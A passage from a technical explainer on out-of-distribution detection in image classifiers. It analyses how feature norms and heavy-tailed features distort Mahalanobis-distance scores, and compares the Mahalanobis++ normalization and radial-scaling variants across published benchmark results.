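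A typical image then scores about $d/1.8\approx0.56d$, and an image from the wide group scores about $9d/1.8=5d$. When $d$ is large, each group's scores cluster tightly around these values. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the detector must accept half of the wide group, which puts the threshold near $5d$. An OOD input with twice the typical spread scores about $4d/1.8\approx2.2d$, so the detector accepts it.

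With $d=1024$, typical images score about 570, the OOD input scores about 2,280 and the threshold is about 5,100. If every image had standard deviation 1, the threshold would be about 1,100 and the same OOD input would score about 4,100. In the two-group example, the FPR95 for such inputs is 100%, but their AUROC is 90% because they score higher than 90% of ID images.

The size of the effect depends on how common the wide images are. If they made up 4% of the data instead of 10%, the threshold would fall among the typical images, and the detector would reject the OOD input. A smoother distribution gives a less extreme result. If the residuals follow a multivariate Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, the threshold is near $2.6d$, and the detector accepts points up to 1.9 times as far from the class mean as the median ID image. For Gaussian features in 1,024 dimensions, the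 factor is 1.04.

A large average gap between ID and OOD distances therefore doesn't guarantee a low FPR95. Janiak and colleagues measured how much more OOD inputs contribute to the distance than ID inputs, on average, along each eigenvector of the covariance. The image transformer BEiTv2 had larger gaps in many directions when fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K than when fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K, but its FPR95 was about the same or worse. They didn't test whether heavy tails were the reason.

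### Why short feature vectors pass

Müller and Hein plotted the Mahalanobis distance of test images against their feature norm. For SwinV2-B, images with larger norms consistently had larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. They found the same correlation in a ConvNeXt and a CLIP-pretrained ViT, but none in the augreg ViT, whose norms vary little. They attribute the correlation to large differences in average norm between classes.

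Feature norms can also distort the scores of other density models. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns a density through invertible transformations. The paper notes that a perfect image of a cat could count as OOD because its feature norm is unusually high.

To see how length enters the Mahalanobis distance, keep the direction of a feature vector $z$ fixed and multiply its length by $\alpha$:

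$$D_c(\alpha z)=\alpha^2\,z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z-2\alpha\,\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z+\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c .$$

This is an upward-opening parabola in $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, the first term dominates, so a long enough vector is far from every class whatever its direction. When $\alpha$ is zero, only the last term remains, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the origin to the class mean. The detector accepts the zero vector if this distance is below the threshold for at least one class.

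In high dimensions, a point can easily be much closer to a class mean than any real member of the class and still pass. Class members are themselves far from their mean. The average distance of training samples to their own class means is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma)=d$, whether or not the features are Gaussian. The detector rejects only distances above a threshold, which is usually greater than $d$.

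Suppose that $d=1024$, the shared covariance is the identity, and a class mean has norm 20. Members of the class lie about 32 from the mean, while the origin lies only 20 from it. The origin's squared distance is 400, well below the threshold of about 1,100. Now take an OOD feature vector with norm 40 whose inner product with the class mean is 200. Its distance to this class is

$$D_c(\alpha z)=1600\alpha^2-400\alpha+400 .$$

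At its original length, the distance is 1,600, which is too large for the detector to accept it based on this class. At half the length, the distance is 600 and the detector accepts it. At twice the length, the distance is 6,000.

Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2-B by multiplying the feature vectors of the NINCO images by $\alpha$ and leaving the ID features unchanged. The FPR95 fell from 58.2% at the original length to zero at $\alpha=2$. The detector accepted every OOD image from about $\alpha=0.5$ down to $\alpha=0$, where all their feature vectors are zero. At least one class mean must therefore lie within the threshold distance of the origin.

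The experiment isolates the effect of length, since the directions stay the same. Acceptance near the origin is compatible with the Gaussian model, although Müller and Hein remark that it contradicts the intuition of tight Gaussian clusters around the class means. The example with $d=1024$ holds even if the features are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance. Heavy tails make the problem worse by raising the threshold.

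### Black images and noise

Images with little content can produce short feature vectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced the NINCO dataset along with 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should reject. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some tests use plain black, white or grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce.

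With a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, whether or not the network had ImageNet-21k pretraining. A detector using the largest softmax probability made none of these errors on the same networks. With a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the Mahalanobis detector also rejected all of these images. The Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of 26 networks.

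Müller and Hein repeated the tests on a larger set of networks. The Mahalanobis detector failed 10 of the 17 tests on SwinV2-B, none on several networks and all 17 on several others. They argue that images with little colour variation often cause only small activations, which give short feature vectors and therefore small distances. The synthetic images had fairly small feature norms in most of the networks they examined, which supports this explanation.

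A result from Bitterwolf and colleagues also fits this explanation. A cosine score, which compares only the directions of vectors, rejected all the black, white and grey images on both ConvNeXts, although the Mahalanobis detector accepted them. The directions of the features were therefore enough to identify these images as OOD.

Success on the synthetic images is a poor predictor of success on natural ones. In Müller and Hein's experiments, a standard ResNet-50 passed all 17 tests, but its FPR95 on NINCO was 69.9%. ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining failed five tests but had the lowest FPR95 on NINCO of the eleven networks compared earlier.

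### Do OOD inputs have smaller norms?

The correlation between norm and distance would lead the detector to accept many natural OOD images if their feature vectors were usually short, but would help the detector reject them if the vectors were usually long. Researchers disagree about which is true.

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that OOD inputs have smaller norms than ID inputs, and they offer a theoretical explanation. Let $a$ be a feature vector from a network whose activation function sets negative values to zero. Replace each weight in the final layer by its sign, so that class $k$ has a vector $b_k$ of $+1$s and $-1$s and a simplified score $b_k^\top a$. This score cannot exceed $\|a\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the features. Park and colleagues show that

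$$0\le \|a\|_1-b_k^\top a\le \|a\|_\infty\,\|\mathrm{sign}(a)-b_k\|_1 ,$$

where $\|a\|_\infty$ is the largest feature and $\mathrm{sign}(a)$ is $+1$ for active features and $-1$ for the rest. If the active features are exactly those with positive weights for class $k$, the norm equals the score. They argue that training pushes ID inputs towards such a match, which makes the norm a measure of the classifier's confidence. Since classifiers tend to be less confident on OOD inputs, those inputs should have smaller norms.

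The last step is weak because training doesn't push OOD inputs towards such a match. For example, let two classes have weights $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1,1,1)$. An ID feature vector $(3,3,0,0)$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of 6 and scores 6 for the first class. An OOD vector $(4,0,4,0)$ has a larger norm of 8 but scores zero for both classes, so the classifier has no confidence in either. Low confidence therefore implies a small norm only under further conditions.

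Park and colleagues still found a real effect when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it against six OOD sets, including CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The norm separated OOD images from the ID training images whenever the labels forced the network to distinguish between images, even if the labels were random. With the normal class labels, it also separated OOD images from ID test images, but with random labels it did not.

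Müller and Hein found a different pattern in ImageNet networks, with and without pretraining. NINCO images often had larger norms than ImageNet images, and only synthetic images such as noise tended to have smaller ones. They point out that Park and colleagues' observations come mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. The type of OOD image alone cannot explain the disagreement, because CIFAR-100 also consists of natural images that resemble CIFAR-10.

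Training can make the difference in norms between ID and OOD images very large. *T2FNorm* (2023) normalizes features during training. On a ResNet-18 trained with CIFAR-10, the average feature norm before normalization was about 0.9–1 for ID images and 0.15 for OOD images. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the norm from an earlier block can indicate OOD inputs better than the norm from the last block. They also caution that unrecognizable images can strongly activate a network, although they expect unseen images to have lower norms in general.

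Recent methods still build on the idea that OOD features have small norms. *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial OOD features by mixing ID inputs from different classes, and trains part of the network to assign them a smaller distance from the overall feature mean. Mixing itself tends to shorten vectors (the midpoint of two perpendicular unit vectors has norm 0.71), so these artificial features are weak evidence about the norms of real OOD images.

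Müller and Hein's direct measurements are the better guide for large ImageNet networks, but they complicate the explanation for SwinV2-B's poor results. Müller and Hein attribute those results to the many OOD images with comparatively small norms, yet they also find that NINCO norms are often larger than ID norms. Both can be true if the OOD norms vary widely, because the detector would then reject the long feature vectors and accept the short ones. The rescaling experiment doesn't show how many NINCO images were accepted because of their small norms, since a threshold raised by heavy tails would also let through images with ordinary norms.

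## Dividing each feature vector by its norm

If differences in feature norm distort the score, the simplest correction is to discard the norm. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ does this in four steps:

1. Divide every training feature vector by its norm, $\hat z_i=z_i/\|z_i\|$.
2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance from these normalized vectors, with the usual formulas.
3. Divide the test image's feature vector by its norm.
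4. Compute its Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and take the smallest.

The division, called L2 normalization, keeps a vector's direction and discards its length. For example, $(3,4)$ has norm 5 and $(30,40)$ has norm 50, but both become $(0.6,\,0.8)$, so the detector gives them the same score. The second step, recomputing the means and covariance, is necessary because the original ones describe vectors on a different scale. The method has no settings to tune and leaves the network unchanged.

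Normalization puts all features on a sphere of radius one, but any other radius would give the same scores. Multiplying every feature vector by a constant $k$ multiplies the covariance by $k^2$ and leaves the Mahalanobis distances unchanged. If a network gave every image the same feature norm, Mahalanobis++ would therefore produce the same scores as the plain detector.

### When normalization solves the problem

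Normalization works perfectly if each feature vector is a direction $u$ multiplied by a random positive length $r$. Dividing $ru$ by its norm returns $u$ whatever the value of $r$, so it makes no difference whether the lengths have heavy tails or vary between classes. Stretching or shrinking the features of OOD images, which changed the results for SwinV2-B so much, would have no effect on Mahalanobis++. (The zero vector is an exception, since it has no direction.)

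The earlier example with class means $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ is close to this case, because each class stretches along its own mean. With the original features, $(12,0)$ scored 1.9 and $(10,1.5)$ only 1.1, although the second point is more unusual. After normalization, the first point scores almost zero and the second about 15. The two class covariances still differ, because each class now varies almost entirely at right angles to its own mean. This mismatch is severe in two dimensions, but in 1,024 dimensions each class lacks variance in only one direction.

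Normalization is less effective if the random scale applies only to the deviation from the class mean, so that $z=\mu_c+r\,g$, because dividing by the norm rescales the mean and the deviation together. For example, if $g$ has 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates, its length is about 32, so an image with $r=1$ lies about 32 from the class mean and an image with $r=3$ lies about 96 from it. If the class mean has norm 320, the feature norms are about 322 and 334, because the deviations are nearly perpendicular to the mean. After division, the perpendicular parts have lengths of about 0.10 and 0.29, so the second image still deviates almost three times as much as the first.

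If the class mean has norm 20 instead, the feature norms are about 38 and 98, and the perpendicular parts have lengths 0.85 and 0.98 after division, so most of the difference between them is gone. Normalization therefore evens out this kind of spread only when the deviations are large compared with the class mean.

Even in the favourable case, normalized features are not Gaussian, because they lie on the surface of a sphere, and a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix gives that surface zero probability. They can still look Gaussian along single directions. For example, if points are spread evenly over a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, each coordinate is very nearly normal. Müller and Hein claim only that normalization improves the fit to the model. Comparing the observed norms with simulated ones is no longer a useful check, because normalization sets every norm to 1.

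### How much the fit improves

Müller and Hein repeated their other checks on the normalized features. The QQ plots for SwinV2-B, DeiT3-B and the augreg2 ViT moved closer to the diagonal, mainly because the long tails shrank. The plots for the augreg ViT, which were already close to the diagonal, hardly changed.

Normalization lowered the variance-deviation score for SwinV2-B from 0.26 to 0.12, which reduced the typical error in a class's variance from 51% to 35%. The score fell in every listed network except the augreg ViT, where it stayed at 0.05. The table shows the scores before and after normalization, along with the FPR95 on NINCO.

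| Network | Variance-deviation score | FPR95 on NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 → 0.05 | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 → 0.09 | 56.2% → 35.4% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 → 0.07 | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP pretraining | 0.17 → 0.08 | 57.2% → 35.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.17 → 0.11 | 48.7% → 28.8% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 → 0.14 | 31.7% → 23.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.22 → 0.12 | 64.6% → 50.5% |
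| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.22 → 0.14 | 58.9% → 44.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, ImageNet-21k | 0.23 → 0.18 | 30.3% → 22.4% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 → 0.15 | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 → 0.12 | 58.2% → 31.3% |

SwinV2-B had the largest fall in both columns, and the only network whose score did not fall was also the only one that got worse at detection. Among the other nine networks, the fall in score is only loosely related to the fall in FPR95. The miil ViT's score fell by 0.03 and its FPR95 by 21 percentage points, while EVA02-B's score fell by 0.07 and its FPR95 by 8 points. More similar class variances are probably part of the reason normalization helps, but they do not account for the size of the gain.

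For SwinV2-B, the errors on ID images also became more evenly spread across classes. The rejected images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634 but still well below the about 920 expected from random rejection.

### Results on ImageNet

The main evidence for Mahalanobis++ is a comparison on 44 public ImageNet classifiers. Müller and Hein chose convolutional networks, transformers and one MLP-Mixer, some pretrained on larger datasets, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. They used five OOD sets from OpenOOD, with NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImages-O as far-OOD. They also ran twelve detectors of other kinds on the same networks.

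Normalization lowered the mean FPR95 over all networks and OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it lowered the network's own mean in 41 of the 44 networks. The reduction was larger on the near-OOD sets (62.5% to 52.9%) than on the far-OOD sets (29.1% to 23.0%). On NINCO, the set checked for ImageNet objects, the mean fell from 53.8% to 42.9%.

One unusual network accounts for part of the average gain. A ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, went from 95.5% to 44.5%. Without it, the mean improvement on the five sets would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. The 44 networks are also not independent tests, since many share an architecture or pretraining data. Still, 41 of them improved, and they differ enough that the choice of networks is unlikely to explain the gains.

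Normalization improved SwinV2-B on every OOD set. Its FPR95 fell from 81.4% to 62.0% on SSB-hard, from 41.5% to 28.7% on Textures, from 23.2% to 9.7% on OpenImages-O, and from 3.5% to 1.6% on iNaturalist. The lowest FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%, for a ConvNeXtV2-L with 88.2% classification accuracy. Without normalization, that network's FPR95 was 34.6%, worse than the 24.2% of the large augreg ViT, a less accurate classifier. Normalization thus reduces the need to choose a weaker classifier to get better OOD detection.

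ViM had the best average performance among the detectors of other kinds. It combines the class scores with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variance. Its mean FPR95 was 41.9%, slightly better than the plain Mahalanobis distance but 7 points worse than Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector for 30 of the 44 networks.

Weighting directions by their variance remains useful after normalization. Like Mahalanobis++, a plain cosine score discards length, but it also ignores the covariance. On NINCO, it did worse than Mahalanobis++ in 42 of the 44 networks.

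Normalizing the features also helps the relative Mahalanobis distance. Its mean FPR95 on the five sets fell from 41.8% to 38.9%, with improvements in 39 networks. On NINCO, it fell from 49.2% to 43.2%, almost level with Mahalanobis++. The normalized relative distance beat Mahalanobis++ on NINCO in 15 of the 18 networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, usually by a few points. The overall lead of Mahalanobis++ comes mostly from the far-OOD sets, where the normalized relative distance had a mean FPR95 of 29.3%.

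### CIFAR and synthetic images

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, Müller and Hein tested eight networks on six OOD sets. Normalization lowered the mean FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% and improved all eight networks. FPR95 still depended much more on the network than on normalization. A small ViT went from 25.5% to 18.6%, while a ResNet-18 went from 79.5% to 72.9%, which is still poor. On CIFAR-10, the mean over five networks fell from 33.8% to 24.5%. The relative distance did not improve with normalization on CIFAR-100 and became about one point worse on CIFAR-10.

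Results were more mixed on the 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images. With normalization, SwinV2-B went from 10 failures to 0, the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B/16 from 14 to 0, and ConvNeXtV2-B with ImageNet-21k pretraining from 5 to 0. Of the 39 networks in the full list, 19 passed every test with normalization, compared with 4 without it.

Most of the networks that still failed some tests had no pretraining beyond ImageNet-1K. The ConvNeXt-B without extra pretraining went from 16 failures to 15, and a DeiT3-B without it went from 14 to 15. Short feature vectors cannot be the main reason for these failures, because they remained after normalization gave every vector the same length. Müller and Hein attribute such failures to small activations, which fits SwinV2-B much better than these two networks.

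### Networks that normalization made worse

Normalization raised the average FPR95 of three networks, the base and large augreg ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining and a ResNet-50. Two larger ResNets improved on average but still had problems on the far-OOD sets. These are also the five networks in which normalization made the relative distance worse. The table gives their FPR95 before and after normalization.

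| Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | All five sets | All five sets, relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 44.6% → 49.0% | 13.0% → 14.5% | 25.7% → 28.3% | 30.8% → 31.5% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 36.4% → 41.9% | 10.7% → 11.8% | 21.0% → 23.9% | 25.2% → 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% → 65.4% | 32.2% → 43.0% | 49.5% → 52.0% | 62.5% → 70.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% → 58.7% | 27.7% → 33.4% | 45.9% → 43.5% | 55.6% → 66.8% |
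| ResNet-152 | 71.3% → 55.5% | 26.5% → 26.9% | 44.4% → 38.3% | 51.8% → 64.7% |

Müller and Hein explain the augreg results by noting that the features of these ViTs already fit the Gaussian model well. This explains why normalization does not help, but not why it makes detection worse. On NINCO, it raised the FPR95 of the large augreg ViT from 24.2% to 28.9%. If the norms were all equal, normalization would not change the scores, so the remaining differences in norm must have helped the detector. This is plausible because, under a well-fitting Gaussian, an unusual norm is evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

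Augreg training does not always lead to this outcome. The small augreg ViT with the same pretraining improved from 36.7% to 31.7% on the five sets, and the tiny one from 55.5% to 48.0%. The tiny ViT's gain came entirely from the far-OOD sets, and it became slightly worse on NINCO.

The ResNets show a different pattern. Normalization improved their results on near-OOD images by 10 to 16 points, but it hurt ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on far-OOD images. With the relative distance, it severely hurt results on far-OOD images. ResNet-152 worsened from 45.9% to 68.7% on those images, although it improved by two points on near-OOD images. The study does not explain these results. The length of the feature vector may help identify far-OOD images in ResNets, or refitting the covariance may give less weight to the directions in which those images differ.

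Normalization raised ResNet-50's average AUROC from 86.5% to 87.5% but worsened its FPR95. It therefore improved the overall ranking of ID and OOD images, but the detector accepted more OOD images at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images.

### Normalization during training

Mahalanobis++ is a post-hoc method, meaning that it works on an already trained network. Several earlier methods normalize features during training as well as at test time. Müller and Hein regard these as a separate line of work, because normalizing at test time is an obvious step only if the network was trained with normalized features.

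SSD (Sehwag and colleagues, 2021) trains a network with a contrastive loss, which compares images by the directions of their features, and then applies the Mahalanobis distance to the normalized features. CIDER (Ming and colleagues, 2023) adds a loss term that spreads the classes apart on the sphere and detects OOD inputs by their distance to nearby training features. Haas and colleagues (2023) normalize features during both training and testing. They suggest that this makes each class contract tightly around its mean early in training, which might help detection.

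Normalization can be essential, most clearly for networks trained with a contrastive loss. This loss uses only the directions of the features and does not directly constrain their length, and the plain Mahalanobis distance does very badly on these networks. For a contrastive ResNet-50 on ImageNet, normalization lowered the FPR95 on NINCO from 98.3% to 59.6%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FPR95 from 81.8% to 18.6% for a contrastive ResNet-50 and from 78.7% to 17.6% for a contrastive ResNet-34.

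Müller and Hein also compared Mahalanobis++ with SSD+, the version of SSD that uses class labels in training and replaces the class means with the cluster centres of the normalized features. SSD+ with a contrastive ResNet-50 had an FPR95 between 65.7% and 67.8%, depending on the number of clusters, compared with 18.4% for Mahalanobis++ with ConvNeXtV2-L. They use this to argue for post-hoc methods, which can use the best available network. The comparison is not a fair test of the two detectors, because ConvNeXtV2-L is a much stronger network. Mahalanobis++ with a standard ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 61.0% on NINCO, so most of the gap comes from the network.

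#### Using the norm as the signal

Some methods normalize features in training but use the original norm to detect OOD inputs. *T2FNorm* divides each feature vector by its norm and multiplies the result by 10 before the final layer, both during training and when it predicts a class. It skips the division when it scores an input as ID or OOD, so the vector keeps its original norm.

This is because the network gives OOD images much shorter feature vectors, with an average norm of 0.15 against about 1 for ID images in the ResNet-18 described earlier. Normalization would leave the ID features almost unchanged but stretch the OOD features nearly sevenfold, making them resemble ID features. For example, if a two-class network gave an OOD image scores of 10 and 0 after normalization, the softmax would assign more than 99.9% probability to the first class. At the original length of 0.15, ignoring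 the biases, the scores would be 1.5 and 0, and the first class would get only 82%.

The method worked well with simple detectors. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, scoring by the largest softmax probability gave a mean FPR95 of 19.7% over nine OOD sets, compared with 53.4% after ordinary training. LogitNorm, an earlier method that normalizes the class scores instead of the features, gave 22.1%. According to Müller and Hein, Haas and colleagues (2024) also used the norm of the unnormalized features as the OOD score.

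*T2FNorm* explains the short OOD vectors by the absence of features that the network learned to recognize in the training classes. The training loss does not enforce this difference in length, because dividing by the norm makes the loss depend only on the vector's direction. The separation by norm is an observation about the trained networks, and the experiments cover only CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data.

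These methods are consistent with Mahalanobis++ because they apply to different networks. The norm is a useful signal if training has made OOD features short. In ordinary ImageNet classifiers, natural OOD images often have longer feature vectors than in-distribution images, so a detector that flags short vectors as OOD would make many mistakes.

### Independent tests

Most later tests of Mahalanobis++ by other researchers agree with the original study on the direction of the effect but not on its size. *MahaVar* reports the largest gain. In a test that appears to use CIFAR-100 as the ID data, normalization lowered the average FPR95 from 90.7% to 70.3% and raised the AUROC from 66.9% to 82.8%. Much of this gain was possible because the detector performed very poorly without normalization. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the normalized detector's AUROC was 77.0%, still below the 78.5% for the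 largest softmax probability.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 detectors on four datasets of small images. It measured performance by the classification risk that remains as a detector rejects more inputs, and left misclassified ID images out of the OOD comparisons. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain distance in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, but in only 61% of those on fine-tuned ViTs. It was rarely among the detectors that tied statistically for first place. On ImageNet, however, it was the best detector in 34% of the comparisons, more than any other detector, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

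Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller gain on ImageNet. They tested 12 transformers on the same five OOD sets as Müller and Hein. Normalization improved ten of them, but the mean FPR95 fell only from 37.2% to 36.0%. The relative distance improved by a similar amount, from 37.2% to 36.1%. Their selection includes no SwinV2 or ConvNeXt networks, which gained a great deal in the original study. This explains only part of the difference, because the gains also differ for networks of the same type. For a CLIP-pretrained ViT-B, the FPR95 fell from 33.5% to 27.8% in their test and from 43.2% to 28.1% in Müller and Hein's. The results with normalization are nearly identical, so the gains differ mainly because the plain distance had a higher FPR95 in Müller and Hein's test. Different checkpoints or covariance computations could be responsible.

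The two networks that became worse in Janiak and colleagues' test were both ViTs with ImageNet-21k pretraining. The base model rose from 35.7% to 38.7% and the large model from 25.3% to 28.2%. They have the same type and size as the two augreg ViTs that failed in the original study, and the increases are almost the same. Whether or not the checkpoints are identical, this supports the view that such networks fail consistently and that the failures are not noise in one experiment.

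Newer work already treats the normalized detector, Mahalanobis++, as a standard baseline. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) uses Müller and Hein's evaluation protocol and tests whether a score based on how features change from layer to layer adds anything to Mahalanobis++.

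## Partial normalization and the geometry that favours it

Mahalanobis++ discards all differences in feature norm, which improved most networks but hurt a few whose norms seem to carry useful information. Janiak and colleagues propose a version with an adjustable strength. Their radial scaling divides each feature vector by a power of its norm:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}},\qquad \|\phi_\beta(z)\|=\|z\|^{1-\beta}.$$

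The direction of each feature vector stays the same for every $\beta$. With $\beta=0$ the features do not change, and $\beta=1$ gives full L2 normalization. The remaining steps are the same as in Mahalanobis++.

Suppose the mean feature vectors of two classes have norms 10 and 40. Within each class, feature vectors deviate perpendicular to the mean, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 2 in the second. If these deviations are small compared with the norm, scaling divides them by about the same factor as it divides the class mean.

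| $\beta$ | Norms of the two class means | Sideways standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 and 1,600 | 10 and 80 |
| 0 | 10 and 40 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 and 6.3 | 0.32 and 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 and 0.025 | 0.01 and 0.00125 |

Only the ratio of the class widths matters for the Mahalanobis distance. Without normalization, the second class is twice as wide as the first. At $\beta=0.5$ the widths are equal, so one covariance fits both classes, and at $\beta=1$ the first class is twice as wide as the second. Partial normalization works best here because the spread grows with the square root of the norm. If the spread grew in proportion to the norm, full normalization would be best.

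Radial scaling also changes the shape of each class, because it multiplies small deviations along the class mean by an extra factor of $|1-\beta|$ compared with sideways ones. In the earlier example with means $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$, each class had a standard deviation of 2 along its own mean and 0.5 sideways. With $\beta=0.75$, the extra factor is 0.25, so both classes become nearly circular, with almost the same covariance. The point $(12,0)$, one standard deviation out, scores about 1, and $(10,1.5)$, three standard deviations out, scores about 9, as they would under each class's own covariance. The plain distance gave 1.9 and 1.1, and full normalization gave almost zero and about 15. In 1,024 dimensions this effect is probably small, since it affects only one direction per class.

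Values of $\beta$ above 1 reverse the order of the norms. At $\beta=2$, the vector that was four times shorter becomes four times longer. This could help the detector reject black images and other inputs with small activations, but it would also move long OOD vectors towards the origin. Janiak and colleagues' description of $\beta>1$ as pushing features towards the unit sphere is misleading, because features reach the sphere at $\beta=1$ and cross to the other side as $\beta$ increases further.

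Negative values of $\beta$ exaggerate differences in norm, so at $\beta=-1$ a ratio of 4 between two norms becomes 16. Janiak and colleagues suggest that this may help when the classes are already well separated and far from the origin, because it leaves a larger empty region around the origin where OOD inputs would stand out.

### Predicting β from other OOD datasets

In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, Janiak and colleagues searched 21 values of $\beta$ between −2 and 3. The best value varied widely between networks and OOD sets. The table gives the mean FPR95 over 15 networks and five OOD sets.

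| Detector | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=1$ | Predicted $\beta$ | Best $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 41.5% | 39.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.5% | 36.8% | 36.1% | 35.3% |

The last column shows results for the best $\beta$, chosen using the test OOD images. These results cannot be worse than those for $\beta=0$ or $\beta=1$ because the search included both. The relative distance improved less for every choice of $\beta$, perhaps because subtracting the distance to a single overall Gaussian already removes some of the effect of the norm.

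Janiak and colleagues used a regression to predict $\beta$ from measurements of the ID features, such as the eigenvalues of their covariance. Fitting the regression required OOD images, although the paper's conclusion describes the approach as using only in-distribution data. To predict $\beta$ for NINCO, for example, they trained the regression on the best values for the other OOD sets. They acknowledge the similarity to outlier exposure, which trains a detector on auxiliary OOD data.

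The same networks also appeared in both training and testing, so the regression's accuracy could come from measurements that identify each network and the values of $\beta$ that had worked for it on other OOD sets. The experiment tests the prediction on a new OOD dataset but not on a new network, which is the harder case for someone choosing $\beta$ in practice.

The predictions were inaccurate. For the standard distance, $R^2$ was 0.25 and the predicted $\beta$ missed the best value by 0.72 on average, where the gap between no normalization and full normalization is 1. For the relative distance, $R^2$ was 0.47 and the average error was 0.89. The predicted $\beta$ still captured half of the possible improvement over full normalization for the standard distance, so FPR95 may change slowly near the best $\beta$ in many networks.

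Full normalization hurt a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k but not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, raising its FPR95 from 53.2% to 57.7%. The FPR95 was 51.8% at the predicted $\beta$ and 49.3% at the best one. The relative distance had an FPR95 of 39.8% with or without full normalization, so the choice of distance mattered far more than $\beta$ for this network.

In Janiak and colleagues' list of checkpoints, this network is an augreg ViT, and so are the two fine-tuned ViTs that full normalization made worse in their test. This strengthens the link between the augreg training recipe and the failures of Mahalanobis++. Model size also matters, since the small augreg ViT improved from 51.0% to 41.6%.

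### Intrinsic dimension and eigenvalue slope

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that would predict how well a Mahalanobis detector works, and settled on the product of two numbers.

The first is local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how many directions the features vary in around a given point. Features with 768 coordinates might lie close to a curved surface with only 20 dimensions. If points fill an $m$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ evenly, the share within distance $r$ of the centre is $(r/R)^m$, and the average of $-\log(r/R)$ is $1/m$. The estimator reverses this calculation, using the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ from $z$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

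$$\mathrm{LID}_k(z)=-\left[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}.$$

The estimate is 1.4 for three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, and 7.1 for three at distances 3, 3.5 and 4. The second estimate is higher because in many dimensions most neighbours lie near the edge of the ball. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged the estimate over the dataset to get a single number $m$.

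The second number measures how quickly the eigenvalues of the shared covariance fall. It is the absolute slope, $|s|$, of a straight line $\log\lambda_i\approx a+s\,i$ fitted to the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest. If $|s|=0.006$, each eigenvalue is about 0.6% smaller than the one before, and the variance falls by a factor of about 100 over 768 directions.

Networks with a smaller product $m|s|$ tended to have a lower FPR95. For the standard distance, Janiak and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.85 in magnitude between the two. They explain it as a trade-off in which networks with fewer local dimensions need more compact classes. This might explain why $m$ and $|s|$ offset each other, but not why a lower product should be better.

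A second explanation concerns the spread of the ID distances. With the residual $\delta=z-\hat\mu_c$, the distance is the product of a size and a "stretch":

$$D_c(z)=\|\delta\|^2\,W,\qquad W=\frac{\delta^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

The stretch $W$ is large when the residual points in directions of low variance. Janiak and colleagues measure instability by the variance of $\log D_c$ over ID inputs, and associate LID with the size and the eigenvalue slope with the stretch. A large variance of $\log D_c$ usually means a high threshold compared with the typical distance. This variance is about 0.002 for Gaussian features in 1,024 dimensions, and about 0.43 in the earlier example where 10% of the images had three times the usual standard deviation.

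They tested the link by fitting a weighted sum of log LID and the slope and curvature of the eigenvalue spectrum to each network's instability as $\beta$ changed. The median rank correlation between the fitted and actual values was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67. This correlation is modest for a formula with three weights fitted to the same values, and it varies greatly between networks, though they describe the agreement as high.

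#### How much the correlation can show

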